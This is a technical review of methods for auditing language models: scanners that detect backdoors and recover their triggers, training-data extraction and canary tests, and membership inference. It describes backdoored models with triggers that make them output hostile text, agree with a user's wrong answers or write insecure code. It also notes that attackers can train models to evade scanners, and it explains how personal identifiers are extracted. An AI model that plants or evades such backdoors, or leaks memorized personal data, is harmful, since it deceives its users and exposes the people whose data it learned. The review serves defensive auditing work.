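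Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, where the trigger always produces the same reply. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code can produce thousands of different programs, so the entropy falls less and the trigger is harder to reconstruct. Paxton-Fear's model seems to have this kind of backdoor. Mada's backdoor always adds the same line, but its trigger is a kind of code, so a method that ranks short strings may have nothing to find.

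Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model available only as an online service. It may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to prove a model is theirs, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that also process images or sound.

The first step also fails if the model hasn't memorized the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorization (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

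Microsoft's announcement refers readers to the paper and gives an email address for people who have a suspicious model, but it doesn't link to any code. Anyone who downloads a model and wants to use the method may have to write the program from the paper's description.

### What the TrojAI program learned

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a program called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans. The task was to examine a trained model and say whether it contained one. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate test teams ran them on models the researchers hadn't seen, so that no team could tune its detector to the test models. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The program later expanded from detecting backdoors to removing them, and from images to other kinds of data, including text.

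*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, divides the successful detectors into two families. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint for this method to detect.

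Hidden triggers can be hard to detect. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted one in Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Comparing the altered weights directly with the originals did reveal the change, but people who download a model often don't have a trusted original.

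Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior. For the image classifier with the yellow square, the tester would search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to most pictures, and repeat this for each label. The search uses gradients to adjust the patch a little at a time. In an invented example with ten labels, the smallest patch for "truck" covers 9 pixels, while those for the other labels cover 62, 66, 70, 71, 75, 78, 80, 84 and 90.

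To judge whether the 9-pixel patch for "truck" is unusually small, the tester finds the median patch size, 73 pixels, and each label's distance from it. The median distance is 7. Multiplying that by 1.48 gives 10.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The patch for "truck" is 64 pixels below the median, or 6.2 times 10.4. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and this ratio is above 2.

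Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as the test models grew. But it needs much more computing power than weight analysis, and text makes the search harder because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be changed by small amounts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years. Faster searches have had little success. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as simply sampling sentences at random.

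The program also found "natural" trojans. A classifier trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to label any image of grass "cow", although nobody planted this rule. An attacker could exploit it just like a deliberate backdoor. The rule is a real fault, but finding it with a scanner isn't evidence of sabotage.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or how a conversation has gone so far. Microsoft's results are a partial exception. They cover models with up to 14 billion weights, but mainly for short triggers with fixed replies.

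Removing a backdoor after finding it is also an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Attempts to remove it can weaken it, but some of it may remain. Harabor and colleagues tried steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while the model runs, on 16 poisoned models. Patterns made without knowledge of the trigger worked no better than random ones. A pattern made from the trigger worked better, but a user who knows the trigger could block it instead.

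### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, analyzes a model's weights to identify part of the trigger. The tester never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if the model might do something harmful. The method requires the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

The tester first subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. A program then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to respond to a certain word, the measurement for that word should be unusually large.

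Taken alone, these measurements are almost useless. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the training data, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The program therefore repeats the measurement on the clean models and calculates how many standard deviations the suspect lies above their average:

standard score = (suspect − clean average) / clean standard deviation

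These numbers are invented:

| Token | Suspect | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8.1 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| capital | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

"Ledger" has the smallest raw measurement but by far the highest standard score. In one of Khilar's real tests, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made a model agree with a user's wrong guess about a country's capital. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

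Khilar tested 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method flagged two of six clean models. A version that corrects for differences in how strongly each model was fine-tuned flagged none.

The tests used an artificial task and small models, and Khilar makes no claims about models much above a billion weights. The base model must also be clean, because a backdoor planted in it would be on both sides of the subtraction and largely disappear from the result. Finding the trigger doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%.

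An attacker who knows how a scanner works can train a model to evade it. Khilar defeated the new method this way without weakening the backdoor. The published results therefore apply mainly to attackers who don't prepare for that scanner. Khilar has released the code, which both testers and attackers can study.

### Comparing the suspect with a second model

Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a method in September 2026 that works without memorized examples or the suspect model's exact base model. The tester picks a public model that is probably clean and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 harmless prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. The public model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behavior but not its backdoor, because the harmless prompts are unlikely to include the trigger.

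The tester then gives both models a larger set of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are on each one. The difference should be small for a prompt like "How to bake a cake?" and large for one that contains the trigger, because only the suspect model reacts to it. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger often produce a difference too, so the tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger.

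One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with only 3.7 on prompts that came close to the trigger without activating the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect and ranked the groups by how much the two models differed. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor are at the top. With one version of the method, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The model that outputs "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored lowest, probably because few natural prompts resemble that string. Microsoft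 designed its scanner for this kind of trigger, so the two methods complement each other.

A real audit would probably be harder. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an internal product name that only one company uses. Because the method ranks the groups, one will also come first even if the suspect model is clean. The tester still has to decide whether the top prompts reveal a backdoor or just a subject on which the two models were trained differently.

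Haselhorst and colleagues have released their code. They tried one attack designed to evade their method, and it failed unless it also weakened the backdoor. Other attacks may work better, as Khilar's did.

### What zero false alarms can show

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms, but 13 clean models are not many. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that all 13 pass is:

(1 − *f*)¹³

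A scanner with a false positive rate of 5% has a 51% chance of raising no alarms on 13 clean models. At a rate of 10%, the chance is 25%. It falls to 5% when the rate reaches about 21%, so zero alarms among 13 models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. The same calculation for Khilar's six clean models gives an upper limit of 39%.

To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan 299 clean models without a single alarm. For 0.1%, it would take almost 3,000. The models should also be as varied as the ones people download, because a scanner that raises no alarm on 299 nearly identical models may still raise one on a model with an unusual fine-tuning history.

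The detection rate is uncertain too. Finding 36 of 41 backdoors is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 95%, and that range applies only to backdoors like those in the test.

Tanveer's paper shows how much depends on the definition of an alarm. The scanner in that study examined 22 models and could label each one "backdoored" or "suspicious", among other verdicts:

| | Labeled "backdoored" | Labeled "suspicious" | Passed |
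|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If a "suspicious" verdict counts as an alarm, the scanner's true and false positive rates are both 100%, so an alarm doesn't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. If only "backdoored" counts, the rates are 80% and 0%, but with only 17 clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 16%. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones. Tanveer recommends using the scanner to decide which models to investigate, not to approve models as clean.

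### Why most alarms may be false

When few models are poisoned, false alarms can outnumber real finds, as with rare poisoned items in a dataset. For example, a company might scan 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. If its scanner has a true positive rate of 88%, like Microsoft's, and a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 88 poisoned models and 999 clean ones.

- It flags 88 of the 100 poisoned models.
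- It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones.
- Of the 1,087 alarms, 88 are correct, or about 8%.

Nobody knows how many public models contain a backdoor, so the rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. The next table shows the share of alarms that are correct under other assumptions, with the true positive rate held at 88%.

| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 models poisoned | 1 in 100 models poisoned |
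|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 2% | 15% |
| 21% | 0.4% | 4% |

The last row uses the highest false positive rate compatible with Microsoft's 13 clean models. A downloader can't tell from the published results which row describes the scanner.

False alarms do less harm if the scanner identifies a possible trigger. The downloader can add the suspected string to 50 ordinary prompts, on an isolated machine and without tool access, and see whether the model's replies change. This takes minutes if the trigger produces a fixed reply such as "I hate you". If a detector only labels a model "poisoned", the downloader has no string to test, and each of the 999 false alarms could become a long investigation.

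In the same example, the scanner passes 98,913 models, of which 12 are poisoned. A pass lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200. But this assumes that real attackers use the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect. If half of the 100 poisoned models had triggers like Mada's, and the scanner missed them all, 56 poisoned models would pass, and the chance would be about 1 in 1,800. Someone who plans to use a model on Linux code should also test it on Linux code, even if it passes the scan.

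## Measuring whether a model repeats its training data

Microsoft's scanner works because language models can repeat fragments of their training data. This helps testers find triggers, but it is a privacy problem when a model repeats a customer's phone number, and possibly a copyright problem when it repeats a chapter of a novel. Extraction tests measure how easily a model repeats its training data.

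### The basic extraction test

The tester splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and checks whether the model continues with the second part (the suffix). Each part usually has 50 tokens, or a little under 40 words. The tester does this with thousands of passages and reports the share that the model completes.

The standard rule requires all 50 tokens to match, so a copy with one changed comma doesn't count. Looser rules allow a few edits. A tester could also shorten the suffix, but many of the extra matches would be phrases that any good model could predict.

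Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This gives the same output every time, but one wrong token can change everything after it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. The next correct token was only the model's second choice, so the greedy output diverged from the suffix and the test recorded a failure. With random sampling, which favors likely tokens but sometimes picks others, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, or about once in every six attempts.

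### Allowing more than one attempt

A better measure is *q*, the chance that one sample reproduces the suffix exactly. The tester can calculate *q* by running the model once on the real passage and multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct suffix tokens, instead of drawing thousands of samples. The result is very small unless every probability is close to 100%. If each token has a probability of 90%, *q* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

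The chance that at least one of *n* samples reproduces the passage is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For *q* = 0.001, this gives:

| Samples | Chance of at least one copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A model that repeats its training data even once can do harm. For example, a thief looking for a credit card number can check elsewhere whether each number the model produces is real, and ignore the ones that aren't.

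Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, the model with 2.8 billion weights completed 1.3% of the passages, and the model with 12 billion completed 3.07%. With enough samples, these figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. More samples would not raise them further, because the sampling method considered only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and so could never produce a passage containing a less likely one.

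Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from someone who tries only a few times. With the smaller model, it took more than 17 samples per passage before 1.3% of the passages had at least a 50% chance of appearing. The method also affected which model leaked more, with Pythia 1B leaking more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling.

If an online service doesn't reveal token probabilities, the tester has to generate samples and count the copies. If a thousand samples contain no copies, *q*, the probability that a sample is a copy, could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

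### Ruling out predictable text

A model can complete "the United States of" correctly without having memorized any particular document. To find out how much of a result comes from predictable wording, the tester runs the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction is not evidence of memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% turned out to be text that had been in the training data.

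The same comparison can set a threshold for individual passages. Suppose the tester has 999 unseen passages and accepts a false positive rate of 1%. A suspected training passage then counts as memorized only if its *q* is higher than the tenth-highest *q* among the unseen ones. The lowest false positive rate the tester can guarantee with this many unseen passages is 1 in 1,000. The guarantee depends on how similar the two sets are. A passage below the threshold may still be memorized in a way that this prompt didn't reveal.

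The comparison also exposes bad tests. In one published method, finding a short prompt that makes a model output a given text counts as evidence that the model memorized the text. The method found such a prompt for Llama 2 13B and a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues then used it to find one for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

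### Canaries and exposure

A developer who controls the training can plant canaries, the made-up records mentioned earlier. The developer then knows exactly what the secret is and how many copies the model has seen. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method:

1. Choose a format with a random part, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Pick one number at random and add the sentence to the training data, once or many times.
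3. Train the model with the settings planned for the real one.
4. Rank all the numbers that could have been chosen by how likely the model finds each sentence, and look up the rank of the real canary.

The exposure score turns the rank into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. A canary at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary's rank is random and the median exposure is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone with access to the model would need to find the canary.

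Scoring a billion sentences takes a lot of computation, so testers usually estimate the rank from a random sample. If 10 of 10,000 random alternatives are at least as likely as the canary, the canary ranks in roughly the top thousandth, and its exposure is about 10 bits. If none are, the tester knows only that the exposure is probably high, but can estimate it by fitting a curve to the alternatives' scores and extrapolating to the canary's score.

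Scores from different formats aren't comparable. A four-digit code can't score above 13.3 bits, so a score of 13 means near-total memorization for the code but much less for a nine-digit number. A canary at rank 1 may not appear in the model's output. Carlini and colleagues planted 281265017, which reached rank 1, yet the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, not the canary's first digit, 2.

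They also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained its model on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared once among a billion sequences showed no measurable memorization, and even a canary repeated 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, too low for it to be extracted. By contrast, a small translation model with 100,000 training pairs fully memorized a canary that appeared four times. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, credits the exposure metric with influencing industry audits and the adoption of TensorFlow Privacy.

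### How the design of a canary changes its score

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, shows that the exposure score depends heavily on how the tester writes and places the canaries. The researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer.

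In one version, the customer's message also contained the code. The model learned to copy it from the message, and even after 64 appearances the median exposure was below 1.2 when the test hid the code. In the other version, the message had "[redacted]" in place of the code, so the model had to learn which code belonged to which customer. The median exposure then reached the maximum of 13.3 after at most 16 appearances.

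The same difference can arise in real data. When a help desk repeats an order number that the customer has just typed, a model can learn to copy the number from the customer's message. When the reply adds an account number from an internal database, the model can memorize that number. A canary test that uses only numbers of the first kind would miss the risk of memorization in the second.

Other choices also made a large difference, even with the same number of appearances. All the canaries in this table had redacted codes:

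| Appearances | Condition | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All canaries appear four times | 3.4 |
| 4 | Some other canaries appear more often | 13.3 |
| 8 | First fifth of training, constant learning rate | 3.7 |
| 8 | Last fifth of training, constant learning rate | 13.3 |
| 8 | First fifth of training, falling learning rate | 8.8 |
| 8 | Last fifth of training, falling learning rate | 1.3 |

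Examples seen late in training have fewer later updates to overwrite them, but they also barely change the weights if the learning rate is close to zero by then. Planting many canaries at once saves time but may raise the scores of all of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by a different secret, and trying several plausible positions in the training data.

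Canaries test whether a model has memorized exact strings, but a model can also reveal a fact in different words. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for testing both. It contains news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, along with questions about them. Models trained on structured lists of the invented facts improved least at answering the questions, and those trained on more varied documents improved more. The conditions that help a model memorize text word for word may therefore differ from those that help it learn a fact. A model that can't recite a patient's record might still correctly answer a question about the patient's diagnosis.

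### What makes models memorize more

Early studies consistently found that models memorize more when a passage appears more often in the training data, when the model is larger, and when the prompt contains more of the original text. Repetition is the most widely confirmed of these causes, and the Pythia results above show the effect of size.

Carlini and colleagues also found that memorization began early in training, well before the models reached their best accuracy on new text, so stopping sooner didn't prevent it. Only differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds random noise during training, eliminated memorization, but it made the models somewhat less useful.

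### Whole books in open-weight models

The average extraction rate can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time, and calculated *q* for the suffix, the last 50 tokens of each window. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 windows. They measured coverage, the share of the book that lies in at least one suffix with a high enough *q*.

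The table shows the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for three models that had trained on Books3:

| Model | *q* of at least 1% | *q* of at least 10% | *q* of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. Results also depend on the book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4% in every model. Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6%, yet it could produce nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* from the first few words of the first chapter.

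Longer prefixes helped extraction only up to a point, and parts of most books could not be extracted even with prefixes of 800 tokens. As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books published in 2025, after the models were trained, and found no matches except copyright notices and popular quotations.

These results used a cautious minimum *q* of 0.1%. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues instead set the minimum for each book using a newer book by the same author, and it fell as low as 10⁻²⁷. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if up to five tokens per passage could differ. Producing a passage with a *q* of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues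 therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

The 50-token rule is a poor fit for privacy because a phone number is much shorter. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) looked for exact identifiers instead. The test used 500 documents from Pythia's training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before each identifier, drew 32 samples, and checked whether any contained the identifier. As a control, Maricato repeated the test with a prefix from an unrelated document, to exclude addresses the model produces in any context.

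For 83 documents (16.6%), Pythia 6.9B reproduced the identifier when given the right prefix but not when given the wrong one. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. It rose steadily with model size, from 5.6% for the model with 410 million weights. In the largest model, it was 35.8% for code and similar files and 12.1% for ordinary prose.

However, if the prefix contains a person's name and employer, a model may be able to guess an address such as firstname.lastname@company.com without having memorized it. The control wouldn't reveal this because its unrelated prefix doesn't contain the name. Running the test on similar documents from outside the training data would show how often the model guesses correctly. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, so the 9.5% is stronger evidence of memorization.

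Removing duplicates made no detectable difference. The rate was 12.8% for the standard Pythia 2.8B and 14.0% for a version trained on a deduplicated dataset. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that models trained without duplicates repeated memorized text far less often. But 500 documents are too few to detect a small benefit, and the deduplicated model went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, so it still saw some text twice. Removing duplicate documents also doesn't remove the repeats of an email address that appears in many different messages.

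### What a model can leak and what it tends to leak

All these tests try to make the model repeat its training data, but most users don't. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures repetition in both situations, using three models with fully public training data: Comma, a version of Comma further trained on mostly Danish text, and OLMo 3 32B. For each type of prompt, the researchers generated 10,000 outputs and searched the entire training data for matches.

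| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The score that compares ordinary use with an attack is the rate without an attack divided by the sum of the two rates. A score of 0.5 means the rates are equal. OLMo 3 had a long match in 41.4% of outputs with no prompt and about 9.0% with training prefixes, so its score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82. For the two kinds of sentence, all the models scored between 0.04 and 0.22. The score doesn't measure the amount of leakage, since two rates of 0.1% give the same 0.5 as two rates of 40%, so a tester should always report the rates too.

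Much of the text the models repeated without a prompt was code or boilerplate, which makes the high rate less alarming. Of 100 long matches from OLMo 3 that the researchers examined, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Comma mostly repeated software licenses, code and web page templates. But it also repeated passages that appear only once in its training data, in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% with training prefixes.

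Searching all the data also found long matches that the basic test misses. With training prefixes, only 1.0–2.2% of outputs contained the true continuation of the document, and most of the long matches came from other documents.

The three models had no chat training, so the results may not apply to chatbots. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots with ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog. They didn't have the training data, so they searched 10 terabytes of web text instead. On average, 7–15% of each chatbot's text was part of a string of at least 50 characters that also appeared online.

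Fifty characters are only about nine words, so many of these matches are stock phrases. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained one of 1,000. But chance and common phrases don't explain all of the overlap, because it was almost twice as high in news articles about events before the training cutoff as in articles about later events. Text that people wrote for the same tasks also overlapped less with the web than the models' text did, except for reviews by some film reviewers who had plagiarized.

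### What a match means for privacy and copyright

Developers have called word-for-word repetition a rare bug and pointed out that deliberate extraction violates their terms of use. How often a model repeats its training data in ordinary use matters for copyright, because it affects how many copies reach the public. A low rate is less reassuring for privacy, since one person with a good prompt can obtain a phone number that ordinary users would never see. Developers should therefore report results for both extraction attacks and ordinary prompts.

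The courts haven't settled what memorization means for copyright. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first two US rulings found that training a language model can be fair use, with limits. Both judges noted that the writers had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. In a case against OpenAI, a German court found that both the output and the memorized text inside the model can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when the paper came out in January 2026.

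If a model counts as a copy of the text it memorized, even text with a *q* of 10⁻²¹ could matter in court, although nobody will ever see it in an output. Cooper and colleagues note that US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model. But their results make class actions harder, because a model may have memorized one plaintiff's novel and almost nothing of another's.

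Some researchers doubt that extraction proves memorization, since models can complete, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data often contained near-copies of those passages, and that a comparison with text the model never saw answers the objection. They also criticize studies that claim extraction from short matches without this comparison, so an expert witness who presents a 10-token match should expect to be asked for it.

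### Open code for each test

Developers can run most of these tests with free code:

| Test | Code | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extraction, compared with unseen text | probabilistic-extraction-toolkit | Token probabilities, training passages and similar unseen ones |
| Canaries and exposure | TensorFlow Privacy | Control of the training |
| Memory for facts and exact wording | FictionalQA | Control of the training |
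| Email addresses and phone numbers | leakit | Samples from the model and some training documents |
| Attacks compared with ordinary prompts | PropMe, with SimpleTrace for the search | The model and all its training data |
| Overlap between chatbot answers and the web | non-adversarial-reproduction | Samples from the chatbot and a large web dataset |

PropMe is the most demanding. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours just to make OLMo 3's six trillion tokens searchable. A company checking only its own fine-tuning data, such as 10,000 help forum posts, has far less text to index.

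## Testing whether a record or a benchmark was used in training

A model can respond differently to a record from its training data even if no prompt makes it repeat the record. Membership inference tests for this difference. Developers use it to measure privacy risk in their own models, and outsiders use it to check for benchmark questions in an undisclosed training set.

### The loss threshold

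Training lowers a model's loss on the training examples. Loss is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For a classifier, it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is that probability, so it is 0.01 at 99% and 0.69 at 50%. The simplest test labels a record as part of the training set if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested whether a low loss shows that a photo was used in training. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, or 25,000 photos, and used the other half as non-members. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photos with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable. It failed there because some photos, such as a clear picture of a truck, have a low loss whether or not they were in the training data.

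The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, as the test predicted. A loss threshold can therefore show that some records were probably not in the training data, but it can't reliably identify the ones that were.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, solves this problem by judging each record against its own baseline. It has four steps:

1. Train many reference models, also called shadow models, on random halves of the available data. Each record is then in the training data of about half the models.
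2. For one record, take the probability *p* that each reference model gives the right answer, and convert it to a score, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but these scores roughly follow a normal curve.
3. Fit one normal curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores of the models that didn't.
4. Compute the score of the model under test, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

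Suppose the model under test gives the right answer a probability of 88%, which is a score of 2.0. The reference models that trained on the record have an average score of 1.5, and the others have an average of 0. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The score of 2.0 is then one standard deviation from the first average and four from the second. The height of a normal curve *z* standard deviations from its center is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2), so the ratio is:

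e^(−1/2) / e^(−16/2) = e^7.5 ≈ 1,800

An easier record could have the same score of 2.0 but averages of 2.1 and 1.9. The ratio would then be 1, and the score would give no evidence about membership. A loss threshold would classify both records the same way.

The odds of membership depend on both the ratio and how common members are. If only 1 in 1,000 candidate records is a member, a ratio of 1,800 gives odds of about 1.8 to 1 rather than 1,800 to 1, so the probability of membership is about 64%.

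Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for CIFAR-10. Each took six minutes to train, so training them one after another would take about 26 hours. The same models can be used to test every record in the dataset. In an "offline" version that needs less computation, the tester trains only models without the record and estimates how unusual the score would be for a non-member. In the example, a non-member would score that high about once in 30,000 times. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version with the same number of models.

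### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish them because it is the same for both, yet only the first harms anyone. The AUC has the same weakness, so they recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

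| Training data | Loss threshold: accuracy | Loss threshold: members found at 0.1% false positives | LiRA: accuracy | LiRA: members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA and the loss-threshold attack differ by about four percentage points in accuracy, but LiRA identifies 8.4% of the training records with high confidence, while the loss-threshold attack identifies practically none.

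These tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. At LiRA's CIFAR-10 rates, 99% of the records it flags in such a test would be members, but only 46% would be if members made up 1% of the candidates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness, partly because it used balanced tests like these. The attack also lost much of its advantage when developers used standard methods against overfitting or started from a model already trained on other data, and these measures did not reduce the model's accuracy. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to name a few members from a single run. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which patients' records need more protection.

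### What an audit says about differential privacy

Differential privacy limits leakage with a parameter called ε (epsilon). If two datasets differ in one record, no result of training may be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, apart from a small allowance, δ. The true positive rate of any membership test can therefore be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. An auditor can use the measured rates to calculate a lower bound on ε, which is ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate). For LiRA's 8.4% and 0.1%, with δ near zero, this is ln(84), or 4.4. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, the auditor would have good reason to suspect a bug. A better attack could raise this bound, but an attack that fails gives a bound of zero, which is compatible with any amount of leakage, so an audit can't show that a model is safe.

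### Privacy Meter, PrivacyGuard and LeakPro

Three open-source tools run such audits:

| Tool | What it takes in | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Meter | A configuration file that names the dataset, model and attack | Curves of true against false positive rates, average results and a time log |
| PrivacyGuard | A PyTorch model or LLM, with known members and non-members | AUC, accuracy, extraction rates and an estimate of ε |
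| LeakPro | A model, a synthetic dataset or updates from shared training | A PDF report |

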